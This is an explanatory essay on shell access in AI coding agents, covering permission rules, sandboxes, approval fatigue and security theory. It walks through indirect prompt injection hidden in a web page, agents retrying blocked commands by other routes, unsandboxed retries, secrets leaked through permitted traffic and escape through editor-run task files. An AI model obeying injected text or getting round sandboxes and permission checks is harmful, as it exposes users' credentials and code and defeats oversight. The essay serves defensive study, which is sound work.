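# Shell and script access in AI agents: why it makes them useful, and exploitable when the sandbox fails

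## How an agent uses a terminal, and what is meant to contain it

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the job is done. That software, called the harness, also applies the permission rules. Three widely used coding agents are Claude Code, from Anthropic; Codex, from OpenAI; and Cursor, a code editor with an agent built in. All three can change files and run commands on the user's own computer, which is why they can finish a long task unaided. Anyone else who manages to steer the agent can use that access too. Vendors try to limit the damage with permission rules, requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a program can read, write, run or contact.

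### One failing test

Suppose a developer opens a project folder, the workspace, and asks the agent to fix the failing tests in the login code. Anthropic uses nearly the same example to explain the loop behind Claude Code. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. This call is only text, and nothing runs until the harness checks it against its rules and passes the command to a shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. Three tests fail, and the harness returns their output to the model. Next, the model calls a tool to read two files, the login code and its tests. It then edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. The loop ends when the model's fourth reply contains no tool call.

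The reading and editing went through file tools built into the harness, each of which does one thing to one path. The shell can do much more. Anthropic tells users that "if you can do it from the command line, Claude can too", and its examples include package managers, system utilities and scripts. A script is a text file of instructions for a shell or another interpreter to run, and an agent can write one and run it right away.

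The command `npm test` starts a test runner, which starts further programs, each a child process of the one that launched it. Child processes normally inherit environment variables, which are named values that one program passes to the next. These range from the user's language setting to access tokens for GitHub or a cloud account. A short, familiar command can therefore run thousands of lines of project code with the user's permissions and tokens.

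When the harness refuses a call, the model gets a rejection message instead of the output. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Trying a different approach is useful when a build tool is missing, but it also means that the model often tries another route when the harness blocks one.

### The layers an action meets

The first layer is the model itself, which may decline to make a dangerous call. This behaviour comes from training, and no setting guarantees it. If the model does emit a dangerous call, the harness has to stop it, according to *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a comparison of the three products for the security firm NCC Group.

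In Claude Code, a user or administrator can set permission rules that mark a type of action as deny, ask or allow. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. A developer might allow `npm test`, require approval before any push to the shared repository, and deny access to a file of passwords. The allow rules work as a loose allowlist, since in most modes an action that matches no rule leads to a question or a review instead of a refusal. For shell commands, the rules examine the command's text before it runs. The same command can be written in many ways in a shell, which has led to a long series of security advisories.

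If no rule decides whether an action is allowed, the harness may show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow that action. Users tire of these prompts. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, describes Cursor users who stop inspecting commands as the approvals pile up, especially when they run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% does not prove carelessness on its own, but the gap between the two figures is stronger evidence of it.

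Vendors have responded by having a second model, a classifier, do much of the reviewing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode applies explicit rules first, then allows read-only actions and ordinary edits inside the workspace. Most other actions go to the classifier, which blocks actions such as deploying to production or downloading code and immediately running it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

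Products differ in what they let the reviewing model read. Claude Code leaves the results of tool calls out of its requests to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file cannot directly influence the verdict. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that its classifier can open files on the user's machine, for example to inspect a script that a command is about to run. Opening files gives the classifier better evidence about what the command will do, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

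The sandbox is the last layer. Rules, users and classifiers judge an action before it happens, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox while the process runs. The limits therefore hold, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, `npm test` can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, so if a package in the test suite tries to write anywhere else, it fails.

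Not all products arrange the layers in this order. Cursor runs allowlisted calls immediately, sandboxes other shell commands where it can, and sends only the remainder to the classifier. Codex runs routine commands inside the sandbox without asking and requests approval when one needs to go outside it, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents as a remedy for approval fatigue. Since April 2026, Codex users can let a separate reviewing agent decide these requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe this as a middle way between frequent prompts and full access. The reviewer does not change the sandbox boundary or examine what happens inside it.

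### How a sandbox confines a program

On a Mac, the usual sandboxing tool is Seatbelt. It starts a program under a profile that specifies which files, network connections and system calls the program may use, and the same limits apply to every child process. Seatbelt has been deprecated since 2016, but Chrome still depends on it. Haugland explains that Cursor chose it anyway because containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

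On Linux, bubblewrap does a similar job using namespaces, a feature of the kernel (the core of the operating system) that gives a group of processes its own view of the files, other processes and the network. Programs in the group cannot access a folder left out of that view. Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a network namespace with no outside connection, so their traffic has to go through a proxy on the host, the computer outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp, a kernel filter on system calls. Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts file access.

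A container uses largely the same kernel features to give a program its own files, processes and network, and it can hold the whole agent instead of one command. It still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let the agent escape. The agent can also reach anything placed in the container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal whatever is there, including the Codex credentials. OpenAI removes the configured secrets from its own cloud containers before the agent starts work.

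A virtual machine runs a second operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. To reach the host, a program inside has to break the virtualisation software or use a folder or connection that somebody has shared with it. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic contains Claude Code with Seatbelt or bubblewrap, but runs Cowork, its agent for general background tasks, in a full virtual machine.

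### What runs outside the sandbox

In many products, the sandbox contains only the commands an agent runs, not the agent itself. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the harness's own file and web tools follow the permission rules. A setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading a folder therefore does not stop the file-reading tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the web-fetching tool. In the example of the failing test, the sandbox would have contained both test runs but not the edit between them.

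Several helper programs also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. They include hooks, which are commands the user has told the harness to run automatically at set moments, such as before each tool call. They also include local MCP servers, small programs that connect the agent to a service such as a database through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Zed, another code editor, sandboxes the terminal and fetch tools of its agent panel, but not the editor itself or its extensions. Codex applies its sandbox more widely, to built-in file operations as well as commands.

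The division matters because programs on the two sides share files. A sandboxed command can write a file that an unsandboxed program later runs, so vendors make certain paths read-only. Zed, for instance, does not let its agent even request write access to the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its hooks.

Plaskett found that all three products also let the agent ask to run a command outside the sandbox. This exit is deliberate, because builds can fail inside a sandbox for mundane reasons, such as a tool needing a folder that nobody thought to allow. In Claude Code, the model can retry a failed command unsandboxed, and who approves the retry depends on the permission mode. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the unsandboxed retry, so a user who has allowed `npm test` has also allowed it to run without the sandbox. Strict mode turns these retries off. To put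 file tools, hooks and helper programs behind the same boundary as the commands, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or under its standalone sandbox program.

### Defaults in May 2026, and what has changed

Most people keep a product's default settings, so the defaults determine how much of this protection is in use. In May 2026, Plaskett found that Claude Code's terminal version ran without a sandbox unless the user turned one on. It relied on its permission system, which by default let only reads proceed without asking. Cursor's desktop version for Mac had Seatbelt on by default. The agent could write and execute inside the workspace without a prompt, but it asked before going beyond the workspace or contacting a host that was not on the trusted list. Plaskett describes two separate settings for Codex, one for what the agent can technically do and one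 for when it must ask. According to OpenAI, the sandbox is on by default, writing is limited to the workspace, the network is off, and Codex asks the user when a command needs more access.

Two of the three have since changed who approves actions. Cursor made its classifier mode, Auto-review, the recommended default on 29 May 2026. Anthropic began switching individual and team subscribers to auto mode on 14 August, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default.

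| | Claude Code (terminal) | Cursor (desktop) | Codex (terminal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On where the command can run in it | On |
| Reviewer of actions that the rules leave open | Classifier | Classifier, for calls outside the sandbox | User; reviewing agent optional |
| Network inside the sandbox | Closed until the user or classifier approves a domain | Open to a built-in list of package and developer sites | Off |
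| Native Windows | No sandbox | Linux sandbox through WSL2 | Own Windows sandbox |

(WSL2 is Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.) A new Claude Code installation therefore runs commands directly on the host, with a classifier as the main barrier, while a new Codex installation has an enforced boundary and asks a person to approve requests to cross it. The two products have also differed in how they respond when the sandbox breaks. If a required component is missing, Claude Code continues without sandboxing unless an administrator changes the default setting. Codex became stricter during 2026. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a release in which the Linux and Windows sandboxes began to fail closed, blocking access to forbidden paths that they had previously allowed. Later that summer, OpenAI removed a popular shortcut for running Codex without prompts inside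 the workspace.

Agents face fewer restrictions on reading files than on writing them. Even with Claude Code's sandbox on, a command can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user lists what to protect. Cursor's agent can also read outside the workspace without approval by default, and Cursor had no mode that required approval for these reads until it added one in October 2026.

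### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

All of this matters more because an agent can follow instructions that don't come from its user. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them.

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test looks up a date library on the web. A prankster has added a sentence at the bottom of the help page, in white text on a white background, saying that automated assistants should put the comment "pineapple" at the top of every file they edit. The developer cannot see the sentence, but the model receives it as text in the same stream as the developer's request, and nothing reliably marks which words have authority. If the model complies, it repairs the login code and also adds "pineapple" on the first line.

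Few of the layers would have caught this. Fetching a help page is routine once the user or a rule has allowed the site. Editing a file in the workspace is what the user asked for, so Codex permits it by default and Claude Code's auto mode allows it without running the classifier. The sandbox, where it applies, also allows writing there. The same controls would allow an edit that quietly weakened the password check.

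Vendors have added safeguards for the material an agent reads. Anthropic scans incoming material for signs of prompt injection and attaches a warning before the model receives it. By default, Codex searches a stored index of the web instead of live pages. This reduces exposure to injection, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

How often an injection works depends heavily on the model. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Turning on Codex's reviewing agent lowered the GPT-5.6 Sol rate to 5.83%, and no attack on the Claude models succeeded with auto mode on. The ranking deserves some caution because Anthropic paid for the test and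 OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tunes them against the current one may succeed more often.

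## Measurements of what shell access adds, and how much freedom users give

Vendors give agents a shell despite these risks because a few narrow tools cover only a small part of what programmers do at a terminal.

### What a general shell adds to fixed tools

Suppose the login tests from the earlier example fail only on some runs. An agent that can only read and edit files has to guess the cause from the code. With a shell, it can run the tests fifty times, count the failures, pull out the log lines just before each one, and use Git to find the change after which the failures started. Nobody has to build a special tool for this, because the test runner, the text-search program and Git are already on the machine, and the shell can pass the output of one to the next.

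The shell also returns errors, which the agent can use to correct itself, and their wording matters. Haugland reports that when Cursor's developers tested their sandbox, the agent kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. The developers changed the harness so that error messages named the sandbox rule that caused the failure and sometimes advised the agent to request more permission. The agent then handled blocked commands much better, and its results on Cursor's internal benchmark improved significantly, though Haugland gives no figures.

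Alexi Robbins, who leads engineering for Cursor's background agents, said in a talk published by Anthropic (2026) that one limit of agents on a user's machine is that they can't check their own work. Cursor gave each background agent its own virtual machine, where it can run the program, open it in a browser and test its changes. More than 30% of the pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that Cursor merges internally now come from these agents.

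GitHub compared general tools with specialised ones more directly in its Copilot code review agent, which looks for problems in pull requests. The agent originally had purpose-built tools for listing folders, searching and reading code, which could return surrounding lines with each result. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how GitHub's engineers replaced them with general tools modelled on Unix programs. In offline tests, reviews then cost more and caught fewer problems, because the agent browsed the repository broadly instead of starting from the change. The engineers rewrote the instructions so that the agent searched narrowly before opening any file. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than in the control group, at the same quality.

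The experiment shows that general tools can replace special ones without loss if the instructions suit the job. It does not measure the value of running programs, because the tools tested only search and read. GitHub adds that its old tools were designed for earlier models, which made fewer tool calls and were worse at finding the context they needed. If that is right, special tools probably lose some of their advantage as models improve.

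### Large jobs, and what their authors' figures can show

The most detailed account of a large job is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Sumner describes moving 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The port took 11 days in May 2026, and one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. The agents then translated all 1,448 files, and two reviewing agents checked each result.

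None of the new code worked at that point, and the agents repaired it largely by running programs. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the harness sorted by file and divided among the agents. The agents then used the test suite to find remaining errors, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after the whole suite passed on every platform, with more than 60,000 tests on Linux and none skipped or deleted.

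The shell also caused much of the trouble. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a folder began disrupting each other's unfinished work with Git commands. Sumner banned those commands in the instructions and split the agents across four working copies. Later, some of Bun's stress tests started thousands of processes and wrote gigabytes to disk. Sumner decided this "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system cap the tests' memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

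Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a Claude model that was not yet public. However, the central facts are easy to check. Willison found an unreleased version of Bun in a personal copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's statement that the product already runs on the Rust code. Sumner also lists 19 regressions, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the new version fixes.

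The estimate of the time saved is much less certain. At list prices, the model's work cost about $165,000, and Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He admits that the team would never have spent that year, so the realistic alternative was no rewrite. Willison considers Bun's test suite crucial to the result. The tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could be run on the new program without modification. Agents working on a project with few tests would have much less to check their work against.

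GitHub used Copilot for a similar job, rewriting Copilot's own agent runtime from TypeScript to Rust. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept shipping releases. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) recounts that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) argues that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. The result was more than 800,000 lines of Rust, an average of over 6,000 per pull request. Reviewers can hardly have read all of that closely, so GitHub probably relied heavily on the tests here as well.

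Both projects show that agents can finish work on this scale, but not how often they succeed, because people rarely write long posts about ports they abandoned. Both were also translations, where the old program defines correct behavior, and an agent building something new has no such reference.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more useful on success rates because it covers many kinds of task and counts the failures. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs (79%) and much less often at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%).

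OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Tasks can also be wrongly judged complete. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. These figures compare months and kinds of task, not tools, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the shell. The Bun port provides better evidence on that point, because Sumner shows the agents using compiler and test output to repair code that did not run.

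### How people respond to approval prompts

Claude Code used to ask by default before every file change and shell command, which, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, meant that users could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic says that average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week and that the prompts require users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts, while its later post put the figure at 97%.

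Anthropic separately tested how often users approve dangerous commands, which an overall approval rate does not measure. Through a research vendor, it recruited 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, and the testers did not know which part of their behaviour was under study. Anthropic reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though it makes errors on other material.

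Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why roughly five in six testers approved the command while they were still fresh. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared because they were in a test environment with none of their own code. Developers guarding their own files might do better, and Anthropic had a product to promote with the comparison. But the failure rate is so high that approval prompts would be a weak safeguard even after a large correction.

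Sandboxes reduce the number of permission prompts. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures are not directly comparable, because one counts prompts among Anthropic's staff and the other counts stops among Cursor's users. Neither is from a randomised trial, and people who choose a sandbox may also give their agents different work.

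At Cursor, the remaining requests mostly concern internet access, so they deserve more attention than the average prompt. Users may also read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. The decline over a session in Anthropic's experiment makes that plausible, but the experiment compared people with a classifier, not with a sandbox.

### How much freedom users give

Many users avoid the prompts by changing their settings. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent, since a Python script can start any other program. If both percentages refer to all active users, as seems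 likely, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly anything.

A developer who allows Python probably means to allow the project's own scripts, but the rule also covers any script the agent writes. *Agent Sandboxing* reports the same problem among Cursor's users, some of whom had put whole shells on their allowlists. Even programs that seem harmless, such as the file-search tool `find`, gave the agent more permission than intended. Cursor chose to build a sandbox instead of a more detailed allowlist. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores the broadest allow rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

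Other users turn the prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% includes people who did so only once, so the share of sessions is the better guide to everyday practice.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users trusted the agent more and were not just getting better models.

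However, experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the text that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. Many seem to stop checking each action beforehand and instead step in when the work goes wrong. This kind of supervision suits bugs and misunderstandings, which the user can notice and undo. It offers little protection against the theft of an access token, because the attacker already has the token by the time anyone interrupts.

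### Whether useful automation loosens the boundary

Much of this evidence supports the claim that useful automation leads users to loosen the boundary, at least where the boundary is a person's approval. In the busiest hour of the Bun port, the agents made 695 commits (saved sets of changes), or about one every five seconds, which was too fast for any single engineer to approve the actions behind them. Infobae reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak periods. According to Anthropic, engineers at the software company Gusto were tired of approval prompts, and this was pushing them towards skipping the checks entirely.

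The size of the benefit is less certain. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, but it did not assign the mode at random, and the busiest developers may have switched first. The effect of experience is also uncertain. Claude Code required manual approval by default during the autonomy study, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had. People who disliked working this way may also have stopped using Claude Code, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

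There is less evidence about how people use the sandbox itself. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, which creates pressure to loosen it, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. The telemetry on bypassed prompts does not distinguish a session in a disposable container from a far more dangerous one on a laptop full of credentials. In February 2026, a third of Cursor requests on systems that supported its sandbox ran inside it. The feature was a few months old, so that share reflects the speed of the rollout as well as users' choices.

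Sumner, and Cursor with its virtual machines, gave agents more freedom and more isolation at the same time. Sumner isolated the agents in the Bun port because overwritten files and crashes were delaying the work, which a leaked credential would not have done. Users therefore have much more reason to fix failures that interrupt their daily work than to close security gaps that only an attacker would use.

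## The theoretical argument: why the same permissions serve an attacker

An attacker who steers a coding agent needs no access of their own, because the agent already has the user's. The agent acts with the permissions of the user's account and takes in instructions and data through a single channel, so anyone who can get text into that channel can try to use those permissions. Neither condition depends on a bug in a particular product, so patching individual products does not remove the problem.

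### One account and one stream of text

A coding agent runs under the developer's account, so unless a sandbox restricts them, its programs can open any file the developer can. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Under Unix file permissions, a program names a file and the kernel checks whether the program's account may open it, but not whether the file is relevant to the current task.

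Ambient authority is a large part of what makes a shell useful, since the agent can use every program the developer can already run. But the same account can read the developer's GitHub token, so a script that doesn't need the token can read it too.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains the second premise by contrasting prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix SQL injection by passing the data separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. According to David C, language models, which only predict the next token, have no such separation between instructions and data and may never get one. Training a model to favour its user's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes it less likely to follow a stranger's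 instructions but does not create that separation. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar general-purpose agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent fixing the login tests would lose the right to edit the code as soon as it opened the help page for the date library, because the page's author has no such right. That would stop the attack, but it would usually stop the work too, since a coding agent is useful largely because it reads what strangers have written and then acts with its user's access.

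### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this kind of failure its name. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that folder. The folder also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

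Hardy argues that the compiler served two masters and could not keep their authority separate. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission applied to which output. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues identify a coding agent's two masters as the person who installed it and whatever material it retrieved last. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev add that the deputy has two parts, a harness that holds the user's privileges and a model that chooses the names of the files and programs to use them on.

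| | Tymshare | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model and its harness |
| Its authority | Permission to write in the system folder | Everything the user's account can do |
| Legitimate use | Saving statistics | Repairing the login code |
| Person without that authority | The customer | The author of a web page, package or bug report |
| Form of the request | A file name given as an option | Sentences in the material the agent reads |
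| What is at risk | The billing records | The user's tokens, files and code |

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a definition with four conditions: the requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The case of the prankster who hid the "pineapple" instruction on a help page meets all four if a sentence on a web page counts as a request.

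*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a legitimate user who acts through an agent with greater permissions than their own. Its example is an employee who asks an office agent for everyone's salaries. Checking the user's own permissions would stop the employee but not the prankster, because the developer whose account the agent uses is allowed to edit the file.

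Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea. Customers sometimes had good reason to write to other folders, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Denylists for agents' commands have much the same weaknesses. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy settled on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it, so a customer without permission for the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

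An agent is harder to repair than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code saved the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they could give each the right authority. A model produces every tool call from its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. Hardy's idea still helps set those limits. Bouras and colleagues built a harness that sets fixed permissions based on the user's request and the names of the project's files, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. With this harness, the injected action ran in 3 of 75 trials, compared with 33 to 47 under broader permissions.

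### Predicting a script and limiting it

No checker can inspect every script and refuse exactly the harmful ones. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof is easiest to follow with one property, such as whether a script ever overwrites a certain file. Suppose we had a perfect checker for this. For any program that only calculates, we could write a script that runs the calculation and then overwrites the file. The script would overwrite the file if and only if the calculation finished, so we could use the checker to determine whether any calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

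Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through every state, but there are far too many. A more ordinary difficulty is that scripts can download something, or read a file that changes after the check. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many exploits against coding agents to gaps of this kind, in which a check approves a name and a later step connects that name to something else.

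Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that refuses whenever it is unsure. The Rust compiler used in the Bun port works this way. It rejects some programs that would never have misused memory so that it can rule out many memory errors in the programs it accepts. A harness could likewise approve only scripts that use a few text-printing programs, with no options that write files or start other programs. It would then have to refuse `npm test`, which runs whatever code the project contains. Commey makes the same point about interpreters such as Python, which can't be made safe by checking their arguments because they accept any program as input. A checker cautious enough to be reliable would therefore refuse many of the commands that make a shell useful.

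A sandbox can block a forbidden action without predicting whether a program will attempt it. In the example from the proof, the sandbox lets the calculation run without determining whether it will ever finish. If the script then tries to overwrite the protected file, the kernel refuses the request. Checking whether a write falls inside the permitted folders is easy compared with predicting what a program will do.

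Such a mechanism is called a reference monitor. It gets control at every relevant event and blocks those that would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied which rules such a monitor can enforce. According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, it can enforce safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows at a definite moment, such as "never write outside the workspace". Keeping a secret from influencing what leaves the machine is a different kind of rule, because a permitted message looks harmless on its own. The leak shows only when the message is compared with what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Commey tested a strict confinement system against 74 attacks, and the two that succeeded both encoded a secret into traffic to a permitted destination.

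### Reach: what the agent can affect through other programs

A sandbox can block every forbidden write and still fail if it doesn't account for how other programs use the files the agent is allowed to write. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or cause to run, directly or through other programs. An analyst can find this reach by starting with the files the agent can write, then adding every program that runs or trusts one of those files, whatever that program can read or change, and any systems unlocked by credentials found along the way. The analyst repeats this until a round adds nothing new. Mathematicians call the result a closure. On a fixed list of files and programs, the process must end because every round but the last adds at least one item from the list.

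Suppose the agent fixing the login tests runs in a sandbox that lets it write to the workspace but hides the GitHub token and blocks the network. The workspace contains the login code and a task file that the developer's editor runs automatically when it opens the folder.

| Round | Added to the reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Login code, task file | The sandbox allows writing in the workspace |
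| 1 | Code editor | It runs the task file, outside the sandbox |
| 2 | GitHub token | The editor runs under the developer's account, which can read the token |
| 3 | Shared repository | The token permits changes to it |
| 4 | Build server | It runs the code in the repository |
| 5 | Nothing | The production database needs a key that the build server does not have |

The test runner adds nothing to this list, because it runs the login code inside the sandbox. The editor causes the damage, even though it and the sandbox both work as designed. This still counts as a sandbox escape, because the agent has caused effects the sandbox was meant to prevent.

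Making the task file read-only puts the editor, and everything reachable through it, out of the attacker's reach. But if the developer then runs the repaired tests in an ordinary terminal, the login code runs under the developer's full account, and the attacker can again reach the token, the repository and the build server. Blocking special files therefore solves only part of the problem, because people write most project code to run it somewhere else.

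The calculation is also only as complete as the list of connections. Commey notes that Git recognises a repository by the files inside it, whatever the folder's name, and that editors recognise a Python environment the same way. A rule that protects such folders by name misses copies under other names. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent's "blast radius", its term for what one mistake or compromise can affect before somebody has to authorise more. An agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still be able to do so indirectly.

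*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether a user or program can ever acquire a particular right. The question is much easier for restricted systems. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, describes one from the same year for which it can be answered in linear time. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes current from eventual limits on what a program can affect, and reach is an eventual limit. In practice, a security team can calculate reach for a fixed set of files, programs and connections, but has to recalculate it when somebody installs a new editor extension.

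### How small chances add up

Reach describes what a steered agent could do, but not how often anyone will steer one. For that, let q be the chance that a session contains an injection, c the chance that the model then complies, and b the chance that the boundary then fails. The probability that a single session ends in a breach is q × c × b. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n sessions is

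1 − (1 − q × c × b)^n

With q = 0.001, c = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ten sessions contain an injection on average. A developer who starts 20 sessions every working day reaches 10,000 in about two years, and a company with 500 such developers does so in one day. If the boundary fails one time in five (b = 0.2), the chance of at least one breach is about 9.5%. With no effective boundary (b = 1), it is about 39%.

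These values are only illustrative, and c in particular varies widely between models, as Trajectory Labs found. The three chances in the formula multiply, so halving c lowers the risk as much as halving b. Growing use can also cancel an improvement. If a new model is ten times harder to steer but its users run ten times as many sessions, the expected number of breaches stays the same.

The assumption of independence is weakest for b, because a blocked agent often tries another route. If each attempt had its own 20% chance of getting through, at least one of five would succeed about 67% of the time, and the risk over 10,000 sessions would rise from 9.5% to about 29%. A capable agent can do better, because each error message may help it choose the next attempt.

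In reality, a given version of a product either has a particular flaw or does not, so its boundary does not fail at random. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the product has a flaw that every steered agent finds. A single company's risk is then 20% of 39%, or about 8%, slightly lower than before. But all the companies that use the product share the flaw if it exists, and each then faces the full 39%.

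One poisoned package may also carry an injection into thousands of sessions on the same day. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. This works best when the attacker practises on the victim's systems. An attacker who can install the same product on their own machine may make most of the failed attempts there, where they won't appear in the victim's logs.

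### Whether a human developer is any different

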